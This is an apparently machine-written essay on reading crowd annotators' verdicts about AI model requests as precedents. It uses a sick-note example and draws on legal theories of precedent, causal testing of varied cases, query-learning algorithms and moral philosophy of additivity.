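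The people who run an annotation project could create some of the missing record by writing an instruction like a judge's, such as "vote to decline only if the school would be misled about who wrote the note". Each vote to decline would then imply a finding that the school would be misled. But whoever wrote the instruction would have chosen the reason, and the annotators would only have applied it. A less intrusive option is to attach to each case a short argument for each side and a list of points both sides accept. If both accepted that the boy's age was irrelevant, a later reader would have some basis for setting it aside, just as the court in *Ashe* set aside the question of whether there had been a robbery.

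## How far does a verdict reach under each reason it might rest on?

The record does not show which reason lay behind the sick-note verdict, but a later user can list the possible reasons and work out which new requests each would settle. If a request gets the same verdict under every listed reason, the user does not need to know which one the 82 annotators had in mind.

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed two well-known formal models that make this possible. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), he looked for the logic by which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them some freedom in new circumstances. His models use factors, an idea from HYPO and CATO, two older AI programs that argued from past legal cases.

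### The result model and the reason model

In both models a precedent consists of the factors present in the case, the outcome, and a reason. The reason, or X for short, is a set of one or more of those factors, all favouring the outcome. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, give compact definitions, which amount to the following:

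1. A precedent establishes that X outweighs all the opposing factors in the case taken together. Any larger set that includes X therefore outweighs them too, and X also outweighs any smaller selection of them.
2. A case base (a collection of precedents) is inconsistent if it implies, for some two sets of factors, that each outweighs the other.
3. A new decision respects the precedents if the case base is still consistent after someone adds it.

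Under these definitions, a precedent settles a new case if the new case contains every factor in X and no opposing factor that was absent from the precedent. If a court decided such a case the other way, its decision would imply that some of the opposing factors outweigh X. But all of those factors were present in the precedent, where X outweighed them, so the case base would contain a contradiction. If the new case lacks part of X or adds an opposing factor, no contradiction arises and the precedent does not bind the court.

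Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a plaintiff who won a trade-secret case. The defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving him, and he had taken security measures. In the defendant's favor, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The judge gave the deception as the reason for the ruling. A second plaintiff who was also deceived and also took security measures must win if the only point against her is that the information was available elsewhere. The precedent doesn't settle a third dispute, in which the defendant bribed an employee for the secret of a product that anyone could reverse-engineer, because the judge in the first case didn't have to weigh bribery or reverse-engineering.

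In the reason model, the reason for a verdict is whatever the judge relied on, which may be a single factor. In the result model, the reason always includes every factor on the winning side. The result model is therefore the reason model with the largest possible reason in every case. Under the result model, a precedent settles only new cases that are at least as strong for the winning side, with all of its original factors and no new factors against it.

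Horty (2025), in a later book on precedent, uses a household example to show how a reason constrains later decisions. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Her mother Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day her brother Max, who is 12, asks his father Jack if he can stay up too. Max has done his chores but has not done his homework or finished his dinner, and Jack refuses because of the homework. If the parents treat each other's decisions as precedents, Jo has established that being nine or over outweighs an unfinished dinner. She has established nothing about unfinished homework, so Jack is free to refuse. If Max had done his homework, Jack would have had to agree.

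Lawyers usually describe such a step as a change to a rule. Jo's rule was that children of nine or over may stay up, and Jack has added an exception for children who have not done their homework. On this account, later courts may only narrow an earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still produce the original result in the original case. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent, and he argued for thinking of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons. That description suits annotators better, because they write no rules, but their verdict in any case with factors on both sides implies that some set of factors outweighed another.

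*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) mentions a stricter view, the "strict model", in which a precedent binds wherever its reason is present, whatever else the new case contains. Under this model, Jo's decision would oblige Jack to let Max stay up. Few people would want to read an annotator's vote this way, since it would let one verdict override considerations that nobody had raised.

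### Seven readings of the sick note

The reason for declining could be any one of D (misled reader), M (minor) and I (another person's name), any two, or all three, which makes seven candidates. On the other side were T (real illness) and L (low stakes). Each candidate would settle some of these four new requests and leave others open:

- Someone organising a surprise party wants an invitation to a dull work dinner, so that the guest of honour will come without suspecting anything. The reader is misled and little is at stake: {D, L}.
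- An adult who really was ill wants a letter telling his employer so, in a colleague's name. His job may depend on it, so the stakes are not low: {D, I, T}.
- A pupil who was not ill wants the same sick note as the boy: {D, M, I, L}.
- The boy's mother dictates the note and asks him to have it typed up: {M, I, T, L}.

| Credited reason | Surprise party | Colleague's letter | Pupil who was not ill | Mother's dictated note |
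|---|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | decline | decline | decline | open |
| {M} | open | open | decline | decline |
| {I} | open | decline | decline | decline |
| {D, M} | open | open | decline | open |
| {D, I} | open | decline | decline | open |
| {M, I} | open | open | decline | decline |
| {D, M, I} | open | open | decline | open |
| Readings that settle it | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

None of the four requests adds a new factor for helping, so only the factors for declining determine which readings a request falls under. A request with one of the three factors falls under one reading, a request with two falls under three readings, and a request with all three falls under all seven.

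The last reading, {D, M, I}, is the result model's. A request that contains D, M and I also contains every smaller candidate, so whenever this reading settles a request, the other six settle it the same way. Conversely, a request that all seven settle must contain all three factors. The result model therefore settles exactly the requests that all seven candidates settle the same way. It is the cautious way to read a verdict without an opinion because its conclusions hold whichever of the seven reasons is the true one.

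Unlike Goodhart's rule for cases without an opinion, the result model extends the verdict to the pupil who was never ill, because it records which side each fact favored.

"Three of seven" is not a probability. The count of seven is based on the assumption that one particular set of factors was the minimum needed, but the verdict may have been overdetermined. For example, D alone and M alone might each have been enough. If a reader allows for such combinations, there are 18 possible answers to the question of which sets of D, M and I would have outweighed T and L. Five of the 18 settle the surprise party and 13 settle the colleague's letter, so the letter's share rises from three of seven to 13 of 18 only because the reader counted differently. All 18 settle the case of the pupil who was not ill.

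### Adding a second verdict

Suppose another panel decides that the assistant should write the surprise party invitation. Only L favoured helping, so L must be the reason, and the verdict establishes that L outweighs D. But if {D} had been the reason for the sick-note verdict, D would outweigh T and L together, and therefore L alone. A consistent case base cannot contain both rankings, so the second verdict rules out {D}. The other six candidates remain possible because each includes M or I, and the party request had neither.

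If a panel also approved the letter in the colleague's name, T would outweigh D and I together, which would eliminate {I} and {D, I}. The four remaining candidates all include M, so two verdicts about adults would be enough to show that the boy's age was part of the reason for refusing him.

Only verdicts for the opposite side can eliminate a reading. If the panel had refused to write the party invitation, D would outweigh L, which is compatible with all seven readings, because in the sick-note case D was weighed against T as well as L. No consistent verdict can eliminate {D, M, I}, because a verdict that contradicted it would also contradict the other six readings and the sick-note verdict itself. Elimination therefore removes the broader reasons and leaves the narrower ones, and it can never show that a broad reason was correct. To establish {D}, a project would need a new refusal in a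 case where D was the only factor weighed against T and L. It could write new questions to isolate a factor in this way.

The point at which a project assigns a reason to a verdict also matters. Suppose its staff had settled on {D} as soon as the first votes came in. That would have committed the assistant to refusing the party invitation. When the second panel approved the invitation, the staff would have had to treat that vote as a mistake or overrule their own reading. The two votes are consistent without {D}, so the early commitment would have created the conflict.

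### Choosing the factors

All of these counts depend on a list, written in advance, of factors and the side each one favours. In law, experts have compiled such lists over decades for a few kinds of dispute. Comparable lists seldom exist for questions to a chatbot. Even the dimensions that legal experts named for the case repository don't favour any answer until someone decides, for example, which answer each of a company's possible locations supports.

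Small choices about how to list the factors can change the results completely. In the colleague's letter, the user's adulthood appears only as the absence of M. Someone else might have listed it as a factor for helping, because an adult can answer for the consequences himself. The letter would then contain a factor for helping that the sick-note case lacked, and the number of readings that settle it would fall from three to none. The result for the mother's dictated note changes in the same way if her consent counts as a factor for helping.

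Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, examines the difference between a factor that is absent from a case and one that is present in negated form. For example, Max's unfinished homework can be recorded either way. If finished homework is a factor for staying up that Max lacks, Jo's decision binds Jack, because her reason was age and Max is old enough. If unfinished homework is a factor against staying up, Jack is not bound.

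The elimination of {D} is just as fragile. The guest of honour at a surprise party will probably be glad to have been misled, and a more careful list would include this as a factor for helping. The panel might have approved the invitation for that reason. Its verdict would then not show whether low stakes alone outweigh deception, and {D} would not be eliminated.

Some factors do not always favour the same side. Particularist philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy argue that a fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. The boy's age counts against writing a note in his mother's name, but if he wanted help writing to a school counsellor about bullying, his age would be a reason to take more care over it. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define every factor as favouring one party, as is usual in this field. This is reasonable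 within one narrow kind of request, but a project covering many kinds would need several lists of factors and a way to decide which list applies to a new request.

Facts that come in degrees cause a further problem, because M applies equally to a user of eight and a user of 17. Prakken also analyses models that replace factors with dimensions, whose values can favour one side more or less strongly. With age as a dimension, a cautious reader could extend the sick-note verdict to younger pupils who ask for the same note, but not to a 17-year-old, who has a somewhat stronger claim to manage his own affairs.

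Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, object that these models compare whole cases and ignore the separate issues a court has to decide. For example, suppose an advertiser in a case after *Carlill* made no bank deposit, admits that its promise was serious, and disputes only whether the customer had to notify it. If a reader compares the cases as wholes under the result model, the missing deposit is enough to make *Carlill* inapplicable. But the deposit was relevant only to whether the company meant its promise, which the later advertiser admits. If the reader compares the cases issue by issue, *Carlill* still settles the point about notice. This is a good objection for courts, whose opinions separate the issues, but it is hard to act on with annotators who have cast a single vote on the whole request.

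### Too few cases or too many

The result model, the cautious reading, settles only four of the 32 possible combinations of the five factors in the sick-note case. If a single factor was the reason, the verdict settles 16. The result model leaves open, for example, a request from an adult who was never ill and wants a false note in his doctor's name to get out of an evening class ({D, I, L}). Most of the 82 would presumably have refused that too, but M is missing, and the result model requires it, however little it may have mattered to the verdict.

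If the reason is {D}, the verdict would reach much further than anyone probably intended. The assistant would have to refuse to help with the surprise party, a cover story for a marriage proposal and perhaps the script for a magic trick, all of which mislead someone harmlessly. The 82 were thinking about a school and a sick note, and they may never have considered whether harmless deception is acceptable in general.

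The choice between the two readings matters less as the list of factors grows. With ten factors on each side, there would be just over a million possible combinations. The sick-note verdict would settle one in 2,048 of them under the result model and one in 512 under {D}. These fractions are not estimates of how many real requests the verdict would cover, because some combinations occur more often than others. Most combinations are unsettled because they include at least one of the eight factors for helping that were absent from the sick-note case. Any one of those factors is enough to free a later user from the precedent, whatever reason the verdict is credited with. With a long list, whoever decides what counts as a new opposing factor therefore has more influence than whoever credits the reason.

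One way to extend the cautious reading is to ask whether a missing factor matters. Zhang and colleagues formalise a technique from CATO, which groups factors under more abstract concerns. If a new case lacks one of the winner's factors but contains another that supports the same concern, a lawyer can play down the difference. For instance, being a minor and having a severe cognitive impairment both support the concern that a user may not understand the consequences of his request. Someone would have to decide which factors belong under which concern, and that decision again goes beyond what the annotators recorded. Even with the factors already grouped, language models may not yet reliably identify which differences matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave models released in 2025 the factors, the map of concerns and 253 pairs of invented cases, the models found exactly the right set of important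 differences in only 11% to 34% of the pairs.

### When verdicts contradict each other

Horty's original models assume that the case base is consistent. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, point out that real legal case bases often are not. Crowd verdicts have even less to keep them consistent, because annotators usually vote without knowing how anyone decided similar questions, whereas judges read earlier decisions first. Chance can also make verdicts inconsistent. If 18% of annotators would help the boy, a random panel of three of them would vote to help him about one time in 12. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a question, such a panel would go against the majority about a third of the time.

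Some contradictions come from the list of factors instead. Suppose one panel approves the party invitation, and another refuses to help a tenant tell his landlord a small lie. If both cases have the same listed factors, {D, L}, the verdicts contradict each other. But no annotator has been inconsistent, since the guest would welcome the deception and the landlord would not. The contradiction is useful here because it shows the project's staff that a factor is missing.

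Di Florio and colleagues give a legal example. In their first case, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and he won even though the product could be reverse-engineered and he had disclosed the secret. In the second case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had deceived him. The only point against him was that the product could be reverse-engineered. He lost, although he had more in his favor and less against him than the first plaintiff. If a third dispute has all four factors, the result model requires a decision for the plaintiff because of the first case and for the defendant because of the second.

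Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) proved in *When Precedents Clash* that, under the result model, two precedents can settle a new case in opposite directions only if they already conflict with each other. Each precedent then also settles the other's case, contrary to the verdict that case received. A project can therefore find every such conflict by comparing its existing verdicts in pairs, before a user asks a question that exposes it.

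Courts resolve conflicts between precedents by ranking them. The 2024 paper first removes decisions that were overruled by a court with the power to do so, or that were made in ignorance of a binding authority. Among those left, a higher court's decision prevails over a lower court's, and a later decision over an earlier one. Annotation projects have dates but no hierarchy of courts. They could let a panel of 100 prevail over a panel of three, which seems sensible if the aim is to learn what most annotators think. Preferring the later verdict is harder to justify. A court that departs from an old case usually knows about it and has decided that it should no longer stand, but a second panel that never saw the first verdict has made no such decision.

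Ilaria Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalises the reason model, along lines Horty had suggested, so that it no longer needs a consistent starting point. Existing conflicts stay in the case base, and later decision-makers must avoid creating new ones. Suppose a second panel considers exactly the boy's request and votes to help him, and a cautious user reads both verdicts under the result model. The case base then implies both that {D, M, I} outweighs {T, L} and that {T, L} outweighs {D, M, I}. If a third pupil makes the identical request, the assistant may help or decline.

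But other requests still have definite answers. For the pupil who was not ill, helping would imply that L alone outweighs {D, M, I}. The second panel established only that T and L do so together, so helping would create a new conflict with the first verdict, and the assistant must decline. For an adult who was ill and wants the same low-stakes note, {D, I, T, L}, declining would imply that {D, I} outweighs {T, L}. That would create a new conflict with the second verdict, so the assistant must help. The contradiction makes the question the two panels judged undecidable, but the cases on either side of it can still be decided. This is a considerable advantage for crowd verdicts, because a project can use either verdict without first deciding which panel was right.

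Users may still want to know why a contradictory case base requires a particular answer. In *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) set out to explain this generalised model's answers through arguments, which earlier work had done only for consistent case bases.

Morello and colleagues instead treat each precedent as uncertain evidence. Their method, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, starts from the result model to find the precedents that apply to a new case, learns from data how reliable each one is, and combines them into a decision with a confidence score. Suppose two applicable verdicts favour declining and have each been reliable 70% of the time, while a third favours helping and has been reliable 90% of the time. In the simplest calculation, the first two together give odds of 7/3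 × 7/3, or about 5.4, for declining, and the third gives odds of 9 for helping. The method would recommend helping, with about 62% confidence.

This approach suits annotators' verdicts in one respect, because a project can measure how often panels disagree and give unreliable verdicts less weight. In Horty's models, a verdict settles a later case because deciding otherwise would contradict it. Under this approach, a verdict only makes one outcome more likely, and enough verdicts on the other side can outweigh it, even if it was correct and the people who gave the others all ignored the same factor.

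## Can the reason be found by changing the facts and asking again?

Researchers who can still reach annotators can remove one factor from the sick-note case, leave everything else unchanged and ask for new votes. If the new panel votes to help, the refusal depended on the removed factor.

John Stuart Mill described this kind of comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the method of difference. If an effect occurs in one situation and not in another, and the two differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. In Mill's example, we know that a gunshot killed a man because he was fully alive just before it and nothing else had changed.

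Moral philosophers apply the method to moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes its classic example from James Rachels (1975). Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. The only difference is that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Rachels expects readers to agree that Smith is no worse than Jones, and he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Readers can make this judgement without explaining it, so the method suits annotators who record only an outcome.

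### Three questions about the sick note

Three new cases each keep the boy's real illness (T) and the low stakes (L), and each drops one factor for declining:

- Without D, {M, I, T, L}: the boy's mother dictates the note and asks him to have it typed up.
- Without M, {D, I, T, L}: an adult student who was ill wants a note to her evening class in her father's name.
- Without I, {D, M, T, L}: the boy wants an unsigned note, worded so that the school will assume an adult sent it.

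Suppose one combination of factors decides every such case. The panel will help if a project removes a factor in that combination and will still decline if it removes any other. Three questions are then enough to identify the reason.

| Without D | Without M | Without I | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | decline | decline | {D} |
| decline | help | decline | {M} |
| decline | decline | help | {I} |
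| help | help | decline | {D, M} |
| help | decline | help | {D, I} |
| decline | help | help | {M, I} |
| help | help | help | {D, M, I} |
| decline | decline | decline | no single combination |

In the formal models of precedent, a second refusal could not rule out any reading of the first. Here refusals are informative, but only because we are assuming that the same combination determines every verdict.

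The unsigned note shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The note in the boy's original request misleads the school because it carries his parent's name. Removing the name also removes the deception, unless a different deception replaces it, and annotators may find the new one slyer or more innocent than a false signature. Keeling's formal model of reasons, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, requires that each factor can be present or absent whatever the others are, and the note doesn't meet that condition.

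If a panel would still refuse after we remove a factor, the outcome did not depend on that factor, though it may still have carried weight. Frances Kamm makes a similar point about Smith and Jones, according to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. If she is right, the two men differ morally even if readers call them equally bad. Likewise, a panel might refuse both the boy's note and his mother's dictated one but be much less sure about the second.

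Asking the same people about every variant is risky, because a variant can change their minds about the original. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson once agreed with most readers that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. She changed her mind after considering a bystander who could also turn it onto himself. She argued that few people would do that, and that those who wouldn't are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger.

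A project can avoid this by giving each variant to different annotators, but then it has to allow for chance differences between panels. Suppose people split 82 to 18 on every variant, though not always in the same direction, and a new three-person panel decides each one by majority vote. Over six variants, the chance that at least one panel goes against the wider majority is about 40%. With 11-person panels, it falls to about 4%.

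### When more than one reason would have been enough

The last row of the table describes an overdetermined verdict. Suppose M alone is enough for a refusal, and D and I together are also enough. Removing M leaves D and I, and removing D or I leaves M, so the panels refuse all three variants. A researcher who tested only these variants might conclude that none of the three factors mattered.

Philosophers who analyse causation have the same difficulty. On the simplest counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz made no difference by this test, although he plainly killed the victim.

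J. L. Mackie's more complicated definition says that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. D meets this definition because deception alone would not have produced the refusal, but D and I together would have, and D was a necessary part of that combination. The combination itself was unnecessary because M was also present.

To explain an overdetermined verdict, a project therefore needs a list of all the smallest combinations that would have been enough. *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (2025) gives a test for whether a combination belongs on the list: the outcome must hold for that combination and fail when any one factor is removed. To confirm {D, I}, a project needs a refusal when D and I are both present without M, and help when only D or only I is present.

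The sick note has seven possible variants. Three remove one factor, three remove two, and one removes all three. In the seventh, an adult who was ill asks for help with a truthful letter in her own name. Almost everyone would help, so if a panel refused, some factor missing from the list must be at work. The seventh variant therefore tests whether the list is complete more than it tests which factor is the reason.

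A well-chosen order can save questions, provided that adding a factor for declining never turns a refusal into help. If the project first asks about M alone and the panel refuses, it knows that the panel would also refuse every combination containing M. It then needs to ask only about {D, I}, D alone and I alone, for a total of four questions. But if any two of the three factors are enough and no single one is, the project needs to ask about all six variants that contain at least one factor.

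### How the number of questions grows

With ten factors on the winning side there are 1,023 variants, and with 20 there are more than a million. If the project can assume that a single combination is the reason, ten or 20 questions, one for each factor, are enough to find it. Most real rules probably fall between these extremes, with a few combinations that would each be enough to decide the verdict.

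Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a monotone DNF formula and a question about the outcome of one chosen case a membership query. In 1988, Dana Angluin modified an earlier algorithm of Leslie Valiant's to get a simple and efficient one for learning such rules, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

Kanade describes the algorithm in *Computational Learning Theory*. The algorithm starts from a case with the outcome in question, removes one factor at a time, and asks for a verdict after each removal. If the outcome stays the same, it leaves the factor out for good, and if the outcome changes, it puts the factor back. At the end, no remaining factor can be removed without changing the outcome.

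In the sick note case, where M or {D, I} would be enough for a refusal, the algorithm might start by removing D. The panel still refuses, so D stays out. Removing M then leaves only I, and the panel helps, so M goes back in. Removing I leaves only M, and the panel refuses, so the algorithm ends with {M} after three questions. If it had removed M first, it would have ended with {D, I}. Two projects could therefore run the same procedure correctly, get consistent answers from their annotators, and attribute the verdict to entirely different reasons because they listed the factors in a different order.

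To find the remaining combinations, Angluin's algorithm needs a second kind of question, an equivalence query. The learner proposes a complete rule, such as "decline if the user is a minor, and otherwise help", and is either told that it is correct or given a case where it fails. The adult student's note in her father's name would be a counterexample to this rule. The algorithm strips that case down in the same way and finds {D, I}. With ten factors and three sufficient combinations, it needs at most 30 verdicts and four proposed rules.

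Kanade thinks expert human labellers could answer membership queries, but he finds it harder to argue that anyone could answer equivalence queries, which he treats as a mathematical convenience. No annotator can look at a rule and know every case in which the crowd would disagree with it. A project can partly make up for this by testing its proposed rule against ordinary requests as they arrive, which would give it a rule that is probably right for most such requests and possibly wrong for rare ones. Collecting only verdicts on ordinary requests looks much less promising, because nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning these rules from random examples alone.

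If each combination is known to be small, a learner can remove factors in groups. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) describes a method for cases where no combination has more than two factors. The learner divides the factors into four groups and tries removing one group at a time. Two factors can belong to at most two groups, so at least two of the four groups can be removed. For a case with 64 factors, this method finds one combination in about 20 questions instead of 64.

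None of these methods works well for an arbitrary rule. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) proves that if all we know about a rule is that extra factors never reverse the outcome, the number of membership queries needed to learn it can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of factors, even if the learner accepts some errors.

Unclear answers are less of an obstacle. A panel that splits almost evenly has effectively given no answer. Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* shows that a learner can still identify the exact rule even if, on average, half of its membership queries yield no information. The expected number of queries is on the order of the number of combinations times the square of the number of factors, or a few hundred for three combinations and ten factors. The method also extends to some errors that go in only one direction, but a small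 panel can err in either.

### Varying cases for AI systems

Feng and colleagues used a version of this procedure to build their case repositories. They began with 33 questions about legal advice, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In workshops, legal experts named the dimensions that mattered to them. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a starting case, one dimension and the number of variations they wanted. In the mobile game company example, the dimension was whether advertising providers also collect users' data. GPT-4 wrote three new versions, in which the providers collect nothing, collect data for themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.

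These variations change the question as well as the facts. The original asks what the company's legal strategy should "include, consider, or be", while all three rewritten versions ask more narrowly about data protection, advertising law and user consent. If crowd workers preferred a specific answer to the original and a refusal for one of the variants, the cause might be the narrower question rather than the advertisers. Crowd workers can edit the generated cases and could restore the original wording, but the researchers added that step mainly to catch nonsensical details. A simple safeguard would be to generate one version that rewords the case without changing any facts. If its ratings differ from the original's, the wording affects them.

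Feng and colleagues wanted more cases, and more varied ones, and varying one dimension at a time is a reasonable way to get them. As a search for reasons, though, it fails when a verdict is overdetermined, because the verdict stays the same after each single change. A project could deal with this by taking a generated case and varying a different dimension in it.

Caputo objects to letting experts choose which facts to vary. Any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so varying only the facts that experts choose can reveal only reasons they already had in mind. If no expert mentions the user's income, no variant will change it, and the project can't identify it as the reason. He adds that groups not represented among the experts lose their say over what counts as relevant. He proposes letting members of the public choose principles such as fairness, having a language model generate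 applications of them, and asking people whether each application fits and why. Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team he criticises.

He is right about what the experiment can find, but someone has to choose the dimensions because the number of variants grows so quickly. Caputo acknowledges that a model might have to see almost the whole space of possible cases before it revealed the important dimensions by itself, which he calls impracticable. His own proposal also narrows the search in advance, though it does so through principles the public selects. A project could keep the expert list and use some of its budget to test changes that nobody on the panel suggested, such as a different income for the user or a different school name. If any of these changed the verdict, the list would be incomplete.

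### What averages can show

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, visitors to a website saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Because software combined the factors at random, the researchers could compare, for example, all the choices involving young and old people and attribute the difference to age. On average, people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old.

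This design estimates the effect of every factor from the same set of answers, without needing a separate pair of cases for each. But each estimate is an average over all the other circumstances, so it gives little information about any one verdict.

The sick note shows why. Suppose a project tests all eight combinations of D, M and I, always alongside T and L, and the annotators decline if M is present or if D and I both are. Adding M changes the outcome in three of the four possible settings of D and I, so its average effect is 75 percentage points. Adding D changes the outcome only when I is present and M is absent, one of four settings, so its average effect is 25 points. The same is true of I.

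Suppose instead that the annotators decline only if M is present together with D or I. M again changes the outcome in three settings out of four, and D and I each in one. The averages are still 75, 25 and 25, but under the first rule the panel would also refuse an adult who made the same request, while under the second it would help her. The averages correctly show that age is the most influential factor overall, but not whether this refusal depended on it.

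The individual results would distinguish the two rules, since M alone leads to refusal under the first and to help under the second. In a large experiment, however, each exact combination may receive few votes, and the design can work with so few because it pools them into averages. The same limit applies when analysts fit a single weight per factor to existing verdicts.

### Factors that change each other's force

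Rachels drew a conclusion about killing in general from one pair of cases, a step Kagan (1988) criticised in *The additive fallacy*. Rachels had to assume that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traced this to what he called the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its factors.

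The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of Kagan's objections. Someone could construct another pair of cases, alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If one pair is enough to prove a general claim, the two pairs prove contradictory claims. Kagan also asked why the contributions should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. If deception multiplied the importance of whatever was at stake, it would matter greatly in a contract and hardly at all in an invitation to a surprise party.

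Kagan's criticism is less of a problem for finding the reason behind a single verdict. If the panel helps once D is removed, its refusal depended on D when M, I, T and L were also present, even if D has a different effect in other cases. The problem arises when later users extend the verdict to new cases, because the reason model and Angluin's algorithm both assume that adding factors in the winning side's favor doesn't change the outcome.

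The assumption that each factor has a fixed weight can fail. Keeling borrows an example from Horty in which someone is considering an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose he runs when it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and stays at home otherwise. Keeling proves that no pair of weights fits this pattern. Score each factor +1 if present and −1 if absent, multiply by its weight (*w*₁ for heat and *w*₂ for rain), and let the man run if the total is zero or more. He stays at home when only one factor is present, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ and *w*₂ − *w*₁ must both be below zero. This is impossible, because the two add up to zero and two negative numbers cannot.

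Dancy goes further than Kagan. His view, holism about reasons, is that a fact can count in favor of something in one situation and against it in another, or stop being a reason at all. That something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue. In the sick note, the parent's name may count against helping only because it misleads the school, since a secretary who types a letter in her employer's name at his request does nothing wrong. If so, having the mother dictate the note would remove two objections, even though it takes only D off the list.

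Comparing cases can even fail to reveal a bad feature. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's example of adding people to a population in a way that creates inequality. Parfit called the inequality a bad feature of the result but held that it did not make the outcome worse when it arose this way. Dancy looks for readings that make these claims consistent, and one reading separates absolute value from comparative value. If a feature can be bad without making anything worse, comparing cases with and without it won't show that it is bad.

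Defenders of additivity reply that the troublesome factors are not the basic ones. Keeling attributes versions of this reply to Roger Crisp, Joshua Gert and Shyam Nair. He imagines a bomb that goes off only if exactly one of two villains reaches his switch. The villains' successes don't add up as reasons to panic, but the real reason to panic is the explosion. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, likewise starts his defence from ultimate bearers of value. In the sick-note case, this suggests treating the borrowed name as merely a means of deception and taking I off the list. That may be right, but the interpretation would come from the project's staff, not the annotators.

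Keeling argues that the reply does not save the additive model, because the model also fails in simpler cases. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to justify an act, and sometimes both are needed. Under his scoring, both kinds of case require the two weights to be equal, so a case with only one factor scores zero. If zero is enough to justify acting, the model cannot represent cases that require both factors, and if zero is not enough, it cannot represent cases where either is enough.

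The overdetermined sick note does not raise this problem, because T and L supply a threshold above zero. If T and L together weigh 4, M weighs 5, D and I weigh 3 each, and an absent factor counts for nothing, then M alone outweighs T and L. D and I also outweigh them together, but neither does alone. A verdict that survives every single removal is therefore no evidence that factors interact. Evidence of interaction would have to be a pattern that no set of weights could produce, such as the runner's.

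Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, doubts that the dispute always matters. He argues that additivity is significant only when both the parts and the whole can exist independently, as a table top can exist without a table. Propositions are different, since nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. The facts of a case are more like propositions than table tops, so if Brown is right, calling their values additive may place no real restriction on the verdicts. An annotation project would gain little from that kind of additivity. It could always make the numbers add up by giving each combination of facts, such as {D, I}, its own weight, separate from the weights of the individual facts. But D, M and I would then require seven weights, and the project would need all seven variants to find them.

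## Can the reason be inferred from a large set of verdicts?

Sometimes a project cannot test altered cases because its annotators have moved on or another organisation collected the data. It may still have thousands of the annotators' verdicts on other requests. If they nearly always refused to help deceive someone and seldom refused only because a user was young, that is some evidence that they refused the sick note because of the deception rather than the user's age. Political scientists and psychologists have looked for such patterns since the 1950s by giving each fact of a case a numerical weight. More recently, AI researchers have had language models read verdicts and write general principles that might explain them.

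### Fitting a weight to each fact

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. A doctor cannot see an infection directly, so she infers it from cues such as fever and a rash. These cues lie between her and the infection, as a lens lies between the eye and an object. Researchers can study how well fever indicates an infection separately from how much the doctor relies on fever.

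Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, give the usual formula for the doctor's side, which treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

*J* = β₀ + β₁*C*₁ + β₂*C*₂ + … + βₙ*C*ₙ

*J* is the judgement. Each *C* is a cue. If the cue is a yes-or-no fact, *C* is 1 when the fact is present and 0 when it is absent. Each β is the weight of its cue, and β₀ is the score of a case with no cues present. Estimating these weights from a record of decisions is called policy capturing. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use logistic regression, which treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds of a yes. A sum of 0 means a 50% chance of a yes, and a sum of 1.5 means 82%. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable.

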